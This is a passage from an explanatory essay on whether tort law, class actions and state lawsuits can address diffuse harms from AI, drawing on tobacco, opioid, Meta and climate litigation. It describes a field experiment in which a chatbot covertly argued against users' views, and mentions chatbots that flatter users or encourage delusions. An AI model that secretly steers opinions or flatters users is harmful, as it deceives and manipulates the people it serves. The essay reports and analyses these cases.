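It could cost far more than that, because the company would have to pay even if the chatbot were harmless. Depression is so common that the maker of a popular chatbot might owe damages to millions of people who would have been ill anyway. Wagner's presumption is milder, since good research could rebut it, but that research might take years. A court would also have to decide how much testing is enough. A developer can run a month-long trial before release, but it can't reasonably wait six years to learn the effects of six years of use. A workable rule would probably require the developer to keep studying its users after release. American courts have not adopted either proposal as a general rule.

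### Is the incentive worse for AI?

Ramakrishnan thinks it is, at least for the most capable models. Regulators can order tests or demand information from makers of chemicals and cars, which partly offsets the incentive to stay ignorant. He sees no comparable system for AI in the United States. AI developers also have most of the expertise and the newest technology, so society depends unusually heavily on them to discover the risks, and nobody else may be able to look for a danger they ignore.

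Strict liability would not solve this. Evidence of carelessness would matter less, though it could still increase the damages. But evidence that the product causes harm would become more dangerous to the company, because a claimant would need little else to win. Ramakrishnan does not assume that AI companies act only out of self-interest, but he thinks it would be equally unwise to assume that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

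Companies' actual record is mixed. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings about a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work without publishing the results. The claimants accuse Meta of burying them, while Meta says the study's method was flawed, and either could explain why it stopped.

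OpenAI has published some research that claimants could use against it. It and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the four-week trial that linked heavier use to emotional dependence. In May 2025 the company acknowledged that it had not specifically tested its GPT-4o update for flattery before release. That October, two months after the Raine family sued, it estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of its about 800 million weekly users.

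The threat of lawsuits has not stopped all such research. But an estimate of how many users are in distress does not show whether the chatbot made any of them worse. Finding that out would require following users over time or comparing versions of the product, and those results would matter most in court.

### Do lawsuits bring the facts out?

One reply to Wagner is that litigation both discourages and produces information. The public learned about PFOA largely because a farmer sued. The jury in K.G.M.'s case saw internal Meta documents, and litigation also revealed Meta's 2020 study. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls, and studies in which bad publicity deterred companies more than damages did.

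But a court can order a company to hand over only the documents it has. DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist and the head of a team that investigated the pollution both destroyed notes, although a judge later had the team leader's deleted files recovered. Shapira and Zingales report that chemical companies have also long offered larger settlements to victims who agree to keep quiet. Employees may stay quiet to protect their income. One DuPont insider later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shapira and Zingales would give employees a financial reason to speak up by paying them a share of any penalty, as American law already does for fraud against the government.

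A second reply is that a company accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it looked for dangers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. OpenAI used this defence in its answer to the Raine family, stating that GPT-4o had passed tests concerning users' mental health. A developer also can't safely rely on the defence that its competitors do no better. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio, even though most tugs lacked one.

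This defence gives a company a reason to run tests, but mainly ones it expects the product to pass. A short trial before release is cheap and likely to be reassuring, while a ten-year study of heavy users costs more and would help plaintiffs if it found harm. The defence therefore encourages short trials, which reveal less about slow harms.

The remaining reply is that the law can punish companies for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a lawsuit if it did not take reasonable steps to discover the harm or did not hire independent investigators. In 2022, Wagner proposed a separate claim for "deliberate ignorance". Shareholders may also be able to sue directors who failed to monitor a serious danger. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, have begun to treat missing records as evidence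 against directors, but in 2025 the state's legislature restricted shareholders' access to company documents.

Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough. The extra damages he discusses apply only after a claimant wins, which is unlikely if the missing research was the evidence the claimant needed. In the chatbot example, damages would have to more than triple before the study became the cheaper choice.

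Courts could avoid this difficulty by ordering research before anyone has proved an illness. Shapira and Zingales favour such "knowledge remedies", such as making a company pay for independent studies or for medical check-ups of people it has exposed to a risk. West Virginia's rule on check-ups let the case against DuPont continue long enough to produce the C8 research. Most states have no such rule. In Minnesota, which had not adopted one, litigation against 3M over the same chemical stalled and later moved forward largely because the claimants could use evidence from the DuPont case.

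## Who can sue when the harm is spread across society?

DuPont's neighbours had trouble proving what caused their kidney cancer, but nobody disputed that kidney cancer is an injury. Some of the harms people fear from AI do too little damage to each person to justify a lawsuit. Others, such as a changed opinion or a job lost to a machine, are losses the law usually does not treat as injuries. Governments have sometimes recovered money where individuals could not, from the makers of cigarettes, lead paint and opioids, and from Meta in 2026.

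### What blocks a private claim

The credit agency TransUnion used to check people's names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it put alerts in the files of thousands of law-abiding people. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report carried one of these alerts. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files, and a jury found for all of them.

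In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a class of 8,185 people sued over false alerts in their credit files, but the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them keep their main claim. TransUnion had damaged those people's reputations by sending their reports to other businesses. No outside business had seen the alerts on the other 6,332 during the period covered by the lawsuit, so they lacked standing, the right to bring a case before a court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote, "No concrete harm, no standing." Victims of a wilful violation were entitled to $100 to $1,000 under a federal statute, but the Court held that breaking a statute does not by itself injure anyone. It added that a risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent that harm, but generally not damages. State courts can set their own rules on standing, and some are more generous.

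Duty is a separate barrier, because negligence law does not impose a general duty to protect the public from every loss. A jury in another case found the power company Consolidated Edison grossly negligent for the July 1977 blackout that left most of New York City dark. Julius Strauss fell on the unlit basement stairs of his apartment building during the blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty, because his landlord had the contract for electricity on the stairs. The judges feared making one company liable to millions of people.

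Strauss at least had a physical injury. People who have lost only money face a further rule, which generally bars negligence claims for financial loss that does not result from injury to them or damage to their property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut a cable and stopped a steel factory's furnace for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from further batches, because that loss did not come from damage to its property. American courts mostly follow a similar rule. In 2019 California's highest court applied it to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles suburb for months. German law also normally excludes purely financial loss from negligence claims unless a contract or a specific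 statute protects the claimant.

Courts also refuse to compensate people for losses that are only distantly connected to the wrongdoing. In 1959 a ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, struck another ship and carried it into a bridge, and the wreckage dammed the river. Federal judges made those responsible pay for the flooding, but not for the extra costs of companies that could not get their grain past the wreckage, because they found the connection too remote.

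### What class actions solve

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Suppose an AI shopping assistant secretly favours expensive products and costs 10 million users $5 each. The American judge Richard Posner wrote in a 2004 case that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". But a law firm may well represent all the users together for a share of the $50 million. Class actions can solve the problem in Shavell's example, where each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing.

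Group lawsuits can work well, as they did for authors who sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books. The case ended with about $3,000 per book, or roughly $1.5 billion in total (Ortutay, 2026, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*). Few authors could have paid for a lawsuit of their own to recover $3,000.

The authors could combine their claims because copyright law gives each of them a right against copying. A class action does not give its members rights they lack individually, and most of the TransUnion class lost for that reason. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, because the claimant had not tried to show that any individual suffered damage or distress. Class actions also work poorly when members' circumstances differ. A court would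 probably not try the claims of a million depressed chatbot users together, because their lives differed both before and while they used the chatbot.

### A one-point shift in opinion

One of the earlier hypothetical cases involved AI assistants that raised support for a law from 50 to 51 per cent. A field experiment has since measured an effect of about that size. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants, chosen at random, used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried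 to change their minds.

Velez and colleagues then treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved that vote 1 percentage point in the chatbot's direction, whereas one open conversation moved it 21 points. The covert effect could have been anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have been zero. A finer three-question scale showed a small shift that was barely statistically significant.

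The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's screen. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it. The result may differ for a subject people discuss with chatbots every day.

No participant could prove that the covert chatbot had changed their mind. Suppose that 30 users in every 100 would have held the chatbot's view anyway, and its arguments raise this to 31. The probability that it persuaded any one of the 31 is about 3 per cent. A chat log would help a little by showing who saw the argument. If the whole effect fell on the 60 per cent who did, the shift among them would be about 1.7 points, and the probability for any one of them who held the view would be about 5 per cent. Even if the shift were 21 points, from 30 to 51, the probability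 would be only 21 in 51, or 41 per cent. With a shift that size, persuasion would be more likely than not only if fewer than 21 users in 100 would have held the view anyway.

A company could much more easily establish the effect on its users as a group. Given this experiment's margin of error, a trial would need roughly 37,000 people, a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift.

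Even proof of a group effect would not give anyone a claim, because a changed opinion is not a legal injury. American constitutional law also protects political persuasion more strongly than almost any other speech. The users' best complaint is that nobody told them the chatbot was taking sides. State governments can sometimes pursue that kind of deception without showing that anyone changed their mind.

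### Jobs lost to a competitor

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people who were never hired. For comparison, Goldman estimated that building data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

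A worker in this position can have excellent evidence but no claim. Suppose a company emails a translator to say it is replacing her with a particular AI system. She knows who developed the system, her loss is large and recent, and the cause is in writing. She still can't sue the developer in tort successfully, because losing work to a better or cheaper competitor is not a legal wrong. This rule dates back at least to 1410, when two English schoolmasters sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees, and lost.

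The rule makes sense because income lost to a cheaper competitor is mostly someone else's gain. If the translator charged $1,000 for a job that the AI system does for $100, she loses $1,000 in income, but her customer saves $900 and she has time for other work. If developers had to pay for such losses, few people would introduce cheaper ways of doing anything. This is little comfort to a 58-year-old translator who cannot find other work. It explains why tort law doesn't cover her loss, but not whether taxpayers or AI companies should help her in some other way.

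She may have narrower claims. Large American employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a worker can sue for pay if they do not. If the developer copied her published translations, she might also have a copyright claim, as the writers who sued Anthropic did. A translator who lost the same job but whose work nobody copied would have no copyright claim.

### Outages and long causal chains

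Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

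AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. Organisations were rushing to patch security flaws that AI had found, and a rushed patch can break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

Suppose a patch of this kind shuts down an airline's booking system, passengers stay at home, and an airport restaurant loses $8,000 in sales. An AI model had found the flaw, a software company had rushed out the patch, and the airline had installed it without enough testing. The restaurant's claim would be weak because it lost only money, and only after a series of decisions by others. Its claim against the AI developer would be especially weak, because finding the flaw was useful and criminals might otherwise have found it first. If 10,000 businesses each lost the same amount, a class action could make it affordable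 to sue for the combined $80 million, but the losses would still not be recoverable.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, sued for losses it estimated at about $500 million, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let most of its case continue. But a federal judge in Texas dismissed a class action by passengers, holding that federal airline law overrode their claims.

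In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil describes himself as probably as optimistic as anyone about what liability can do for AI, but he accepts that it "cannot realistically address" some harms, especially structural ones and those at the end of a very long causal chain. In one of his examples, a leading AI developer publishes details of how it trained a model, which helps slower rivals catch up. The leaders then move faster and take less care. If an accident follows years later at another company, Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make the first developer pay.

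### Tobacco, lead paint and opioids

A state government can avoid some of these barriers. It can sue to recover its own costs, such as medical treatment for the poor, or sue for public nuisance, which is an injury to a right that everyone shares. It can also enforce consumer protection statutes that set a penalty for each violation, whether or not anyone fell ill.

The tobacco lawsuits showed how much money this could raise. Smokers had sued cigarette makers for decades and nearly always lost, often because jurors thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s the states sued for what they had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and added claims under consumer protection and competition law. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the largest manufacturers for about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four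 had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

The legal claims behind the tobacco settlement were weaker than its size suggests. Earlier in 1998, Iowa's highest court had rejected much of that state's claim because its losses were too remote, but Iowa still received a share of the settlement. The yearly payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work rather like a tax on future smokers. Manufacturers raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed.

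The California lead paint case went much further in court. Ten cities and counties argued that manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous. Because the nuisance was the promotion and its results across whole communities, the governments did not have to show whose paint was on which wall. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2017 but limited it to houses built before 1951, which cut the fund to $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the first county sued. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar case in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint once they sold it.

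Public nuisance was also the main claim in thousands of suits that states, cities and counties brought against manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies over opioid painkillers. The settlements total more than $50 billion. But the plaintiffs lost two of their largest trial victories on appeal. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, and the state's highest court reversed the order in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product. In Ohio, a federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties about $650 million, but the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in December 2024 that the state's product liability statute had abolished such claims.

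Despite the Oklahoma ruling, Johnson & Johnson completed a national settlement of up to $5 billion about three months later. It still faced thousands of cases in other states, where judges might read the law differently.

### The states against Meta

The state suits against Meta are the closest precedent for AI, because they concern a gradual harm from software that millions of people use. New Mexico's was the first to reach a verdict. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and awarded the state $375 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Says States Seeking $1.4 Trillion in Penalties*, 2026). The jurors found thousands of violations, each counted separately toward the total (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). New Mexico's statute allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at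 least 75,000 violations.

The state won that verdict without having to show how many children had become ill. A judge considered the effects on children in a second phase, on the state's public nuisance claim. In August 2026 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for what Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, describes as an abatement programme for the youth mental health crisis. The money is for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted their use of Meta's AI chatbots and required warnings. Meta disagrees with the outcome.

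Twenty-nine other states had sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. They relied on consumer protection statutes and on a federal law against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial first, in August 2026. At a hearing in June, they had explained that they based the number of violations on the estimated number of young users affected, then multiplied it by the fines in state law. Meta said that this came to $1.4 trillion, almost as much as the company was worth. Meta also argued that it could not have lied when it said its platforms were not addictive, because "social media addiction" is not an established psychiatric condition.

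Meta agreed to settle during the second week of the trial, so no jury decided the point. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states, several territories and the District of Columbia, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). A court must still approve the agreement. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, and Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

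The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists the changes that Meta must make. Meta will limit children to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with compulsory pauses. It will also block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. and stop push notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check whether the measures are in place and working. These terms go well beyond K.G.M.'s jury award, which gave money to one person and did not change the product.

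### Did the suits measure the harm?

An award leads a company to take the right amount of care only if it roughly equals the harm, at least in Shavell's model. The government suits set their sums in three quite different ways:

| Case | Main legal ground | Sum | Basis of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 46 states | States' health costs and consumer protection | About $206 billion over 25 years | Bargaining, with payments tied to later sales |
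| Lead paint, California | Public nuisance | $1.15 billion, then $409 million, then $305 million | Cost of repairing homes, then bargaining |
| Opioids, Oklahoma | Public nuisance | $465 million, reversed on appeal | One year of the state's treatment and prevention plan |
| Opioids, national settlements | Mostly public nuisance | More than $50 billion | Bargaining |
| Meta, New Mexico jury | Consumer protection | $375 million | Violations multiplied by a penalty |
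| Meta, New Mexico judge | Public nuisance | $567 million | Treatment and prevention programmes |
| Meta, 47 states | Consumer protection and children's privacy | Up to $17.1 billion | Bargaining |

The nuisance awards came closest to measuring harm, since judges heard evidence about what repairs or treatment would cost. But the cost of a remedy can be very different from the size of the harm. Removing lead paint from a house does nothing for a child the paint has already poisoned. A treatment programme for teenagers in New Mexico will also help some whose problems had nothing to do with Instagram.

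Penalties per violation are a worse measure of harm. A false statement that misleads a million teenagers counts as a million violations, whether it made all of them ill or none. This is how four states could arrive at a figure near Meta's market value. Courts have wide discretion to reduce such totals, and the law professor James Grimmelmann told Ortutay that an award of $1.4 trillion was "not plausible" because Meta did not have the money. The threat of such large penalties can produce a settlement, but a company learns little from it about what a particular safeguard is worth.

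Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* that Meta's final bill in the multistate settlement depends on how many of its rivals, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, also accept fines. This is a clear sign of bargaining, since the harm that Instagram did to children in the past cannot depend on what TikTok agrees to later.

The states' shares are also hard to explain by differences in harm. Colorado will receive close to $615 million (about $100 per resident), Illinois up to nearly $768 million (about $60) and Virginia $353 million (about $40). New Mexico, which went to judgment on its own, won about $440 per resident. Nothing suggests that Instagram harmed children in New Mexico eleven times as much as children in Virginia. Colorado was one of the four states that took the case to trial, which may explain why it will receive more per resident than Illinois or Virginia.

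A settlement can still deter other companies. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) compares the payment with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so it is worth about a month of sales. Other companies will notice both the payment and the limits on how long children can use the product, and those limits may cost Meta more than the payment. Nobody has shown that this is the right amount of deterrence. It could be far too little if social media caused a large part of the rise in teenage depression, and too much if it caused almost none.

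The suits were faster than those over lead paint, but the attorneys general began to investigate only in 2021, eleven years after Instagram's launch, and the settlement came five years after that.

### Harms that no statute forbids

According to the Illinois Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general called on the AI industry in 2025 to deal with chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. If a company advertised such a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own research showed otherwise, the Meta cases would be an obvious model for a state lawsuit.

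The same approach could address part of the persuasion problem. A company that described its assistant as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour a law would probably be deceiving consumers. A state might not have to prove that any user had changed their mind, only that the company had made a false statement that mattered to its customers. But a company could escape this claim by promising nothing about neutrality, or by mentioning the assistant's leanings in terms of service that few people read, and the effect on public opinion might be the same.

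Consumer protection law offers even less to the translator or the airport restaurant. A developer that sells software to replace translators usually says so, and no one misled the restaurant about the patch. Each would need a claim like public nuisance, and a state would have to persuade judges that the public shares a right to steady employment or to computers that work. The Oklahoma court would not apply nuisance law to the sale of opioids, which killed many people, so the court seems unlikely to apply it to the sale of useful software.

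A legislature can fill such a gap by forbidding the conduct. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators can impose fines without waiting for a victim to sue. They would still have to decide whether shifting millions of people's opinions by one percentage point counts as significant harm.

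## What does climate litigation show about tracing small contributions?

Climate change combines most of the problems that AI claimants face. Carbon dioxide that a car released in 1970 may still be warming the planet, millions of people and companies have contributed, and the damage reaches every country. Scientists can nevertheless estimate what a single oil company's emissions have cost the world. A Peruvian farmer, dozens of American states and local governments, and the legislatures of Vermont and New York have tried to make companies pay for their share, with little success so far. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to damages.

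### From an oil well to a heatwave

The most ambitious attempt to trace the damage is by Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*. They estimated how much the world economy lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat caused by each of 111 fossil fuel producers. Their method compares the real world with one in which a particular company's fuel released nothing. If E stands for all emissions, e for the company's emissions and D for the damage that a given amount of emissions causes, then:

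company's damage = D(E) − D(E − e)

Climate scientists call this a "leave-one-out" experiment. It is the but-for test written as a formula.

The calculation starts with Carbon Majors, a public database of emissions from each producer's oil, gas and coal, estimated from company filings and other production records. The estimates include emissions from customers who burned the fuel. Chevron's estimated total for 1920 to 2020 is 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon.

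Callahan and Mankin then used a simple climate model to calculate the world's average temperature with and without Chevron's emissions. They ran it more than 1,000 times with different plausible settings. On average across these runs, Chevron's emissions accounted for about 0.025°C of the just over 1°C of global warming by 2020.

To convert the change in the world average temperature into local heat, Callahan and Mankin used 80 simulations from larger climate models to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year became in each region. Finally, they estimated the income lost to those hotter days, using a damage function based on past data about heat and economic growth. In the tropics, each extra degree on the five hottest days lowers a region's growth by more than one percentage point, while temperate regions lose much less. The function also allows for economies to recover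 within two or three years.

| Producer | Estimated losses, 1991–2020 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 producers | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

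The ranges are wide, but even the 99 per cent range for each of these five companies excludes zero. Losses also rise almost in proportion to emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850. The companies' separate shares therefore add up to roughly the total damage, which would be convenient for a court.

### What the figures assume

Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is "no longer an obstacle" to courts hearing climate claims. That conclusion seems too strong for many claimants. The damage function describes how an average region responds to heat, so it does not measure what a particular farm or family lost. The estimates also become less certain for single events. Chevron's share of the losses from Russia's 2010 heatwave was $2.8 billion, but the range is from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The study does not cover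 floods or storms. People whose homes flooded during Hurricane Helene could not easily use the method, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*.

Damage functions can also be fragile. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a 2024 paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz on climate change and economic growth. Other economists had shown that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, strongly affected its results. *Nature* had also published Callahan and Mankin's work. They used a different damage function, but a defendant's lawyers would still bring up the retraction.

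A more basic objection is that the study removes Chevron's emissions but changes nothing else, including the global oil trade. If Chevron had never drilled a well, other companies would surely have sold some of the same oil, so the damage might have fallen by much less than $2 trillion. The developer of the open-weight model in the earlier hospital example could make the same argument. If courts accepted it from every company, none would be liable for damage they had all caused together.

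Some of the study's other choices are legal rather than scientific. It attributes emissions to the companies that produced the fuel, not to the drivers and power stations that burned it. A court that also held the power stations liable for those emissions would count them twice. The start date is another legal choice. The heat losses attributed to a company responsible for 5 per cent of emissions are $4.2 trillion if a court counts from 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it counts from 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change. The later date would be easier to defend in a negligence case, because the company must have been able to foresee the harm.

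The study does not subtract the benefits of fossil fuels, either. Callahan and Mankin reply that a medicine's benefits do not excuse a manufacturer that fails to warn of its side effects. This is a good answer if the company hid what it knew, but a weaker one if it did not.

### Lliuya v. RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025) calls Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide. He argued that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and increased the risk of flooding. He asked the court to make RWE pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of global emissions. The law firm Ashurst reports that he put RWE's share of industrial carbon dioxide at 0.38 per cent. If the protection cost $4 million, RWE would have owed about $15,000, so the principle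 mattered more to both sides than the money.

A court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm sent a delegation to Peru in 2022 and questioned experts for two days in March 2025. Germanwatch, an environmental group that supported Lliuya, says that no other lawsuit over a company's liability for climate risks had reached the evidence stage.

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects owners against interference with their property. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the person responsible must pay to remove the interference whether or not they were careless. In May 2025 the Hamm court held that a large emitter could be liable under this section. According to the court's press release, partly translated in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya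 v. RWE* (2025), an emitter whose emissions threaten someone's property may have to take preventive measures. If it definitively refuses, a court can declare that it must bear its proportional share of the costs, even before the owner has spent anything.

The distance between Germany and Peru was no defence. The presiding judge also rejected RWE's argument that, if it were liable, anyone could sue any citizen, saying that one person's contribution is too small to create liability. The threshold for liability therefore falls somewhere between one person's emissions and 0.38 per cent of the world's.

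Lliuya still lost. The court's expert put the chance of floodwater reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent, and the water would be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to damage the building. Lliuya's side wanted to use a general statistical method that raised the probability to allow for climate change, but the court preferred an assessment of local conditions. Since his house was not in enough danger, the judges did not have to decide how much RWE had contributed to the melting.

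Verfassungsblog's *One Step Back and Two Steps Forward* (2025) reports that people have celebrated the judgment as a "success without victory". RWE (2025) said that the attempt to create a precedent had failed, and warned that such liability would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry. RWE has a point about precedent, since the court's view of liability did not affect the result and other German courts are free to disagree. But Lliuya lost because there was no serious threat to his own house, not because RWE's share was too small. A better climate model would have helped him only if it had shown such a threat.

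### Suncor v. Boulder County

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Suncor in April 2018 to make them help pay for the effects of heatwaves, wildfires, droughts and floods. The claims include public nuisance, trespass and deceiving consumers about the dangers of fossil fuels. More than eight years later, no court has heard evidence about what the companies' emissions did to Boulder. The parties spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court, and then over whether federal law blocked it.

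In May 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court let the case continue by five votes to two. The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to review that decision, and also asked whether it can hear the case yet, since the Colorado courts have not reached a final judgment (US Supreme Court's *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026)).

The companies argue that greenhouse gases cross state and national borders, so federal law bars claims under one state's law. They also say the threat of awards of billions of dollars would affect the whole energy industry. Boulder replies that it wants money for its own costs, not a limit on anyone's emissions, and that the Constitution leaves it to the states and elected politicians to decide how to divide those costs.

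Legal scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles, largely support Boulder in a guide to the case on the blog Legal Planet. They note that the federal Clean Air Act has clauses that preserve state law. They also cite *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court upheld a state award of punitive damages against a nuclear company even though the federal government regulated nuclear safety. They deny that damages are a form of regulation, because if an award's deterrent effect were enough to block a claim, no state tort claim could exist alongside federal regulation.

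People who want liability to control a dangerous industry usually say that the threat of paying will change how companies behave everywhere. The oil companies compare liability to regulation for that same reason, so this argument also helps them. But the federal government has made the companies' argument harder to make by withdrawing its official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for much of its climate regulation. Jenner & Block asks how this affects the case in *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*. Claiming that a federal statute displaces state law on greenhouse gases is harder if the government no longer thinks the statute lets it regulate them.

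Eight justices heard nearly two hours of argument on 5 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito, who has owned shares in oil and gas companies, did not take part. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) describes a majority as doubtful of Boulder's case, while Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, emphasises some justices' doubts about the companies' broad constitutional arguments. These accounts could both be right, since Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* describes doubts on each side. No ruling was known as of early December 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* says one is expected before July 2027. A four-to-four tie would leave the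 Colorado ruling in place.

*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar cases also depend on the outcome. A broad ruling for the companies could end those cases and could affect AI too. Legal Planet warns that the reasoning might extend to other diffuse harms that cross borders, and a chatbot that a Californian company offers in every state could cause such harm. But no federal statute comparable to the Clean Air Act covers AI, so an AI company would have to rely mainly on the constitutional arguments. A narrower ruling might stop Colorado from applying its law to emissions elsewhere but leave Boulder's deception claims alive. If the Court decides it cannot hear the case yet, the lawsuit will go back to Colorado.

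### Climate superfund laws

A legislature can avoid the problem of proving causation by assigning the bill with a formula. Vermont passed the first such law in 2024, and New York passed one later that year. People call them "climate superfund" laws, after the federal Superfund programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. New York's law would have charged the largest fossil fuel producers $75 billion over 25 years for infrastructure and other preparations for a warmer climate. Payments of about $3 billion a year were due to begin in 2028. Each company's share depended on its emissions during a set period:

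company's bill = $75 billion × (its emissions / emissions of all the companies covered)

A company with 4 per cent of the covered companies' emissions would owe $3 billion. The state would not have to show that the company's fuel had caused any particular flood, or that anyone had acted carelessly. The formula needs an inventory like the one that Callahan and Mankin used, but no climate model or damage function, because the legislature fixed the total. Vermont's law instead asks the state treasurer to estimate the cost of climate change to the state. The formula makes the covered companies pay the whole $75 billion, although many other companies have emitted greenhouse gases. Lliuya asked RWE to pay only in proportion to its share of the world's emissions.

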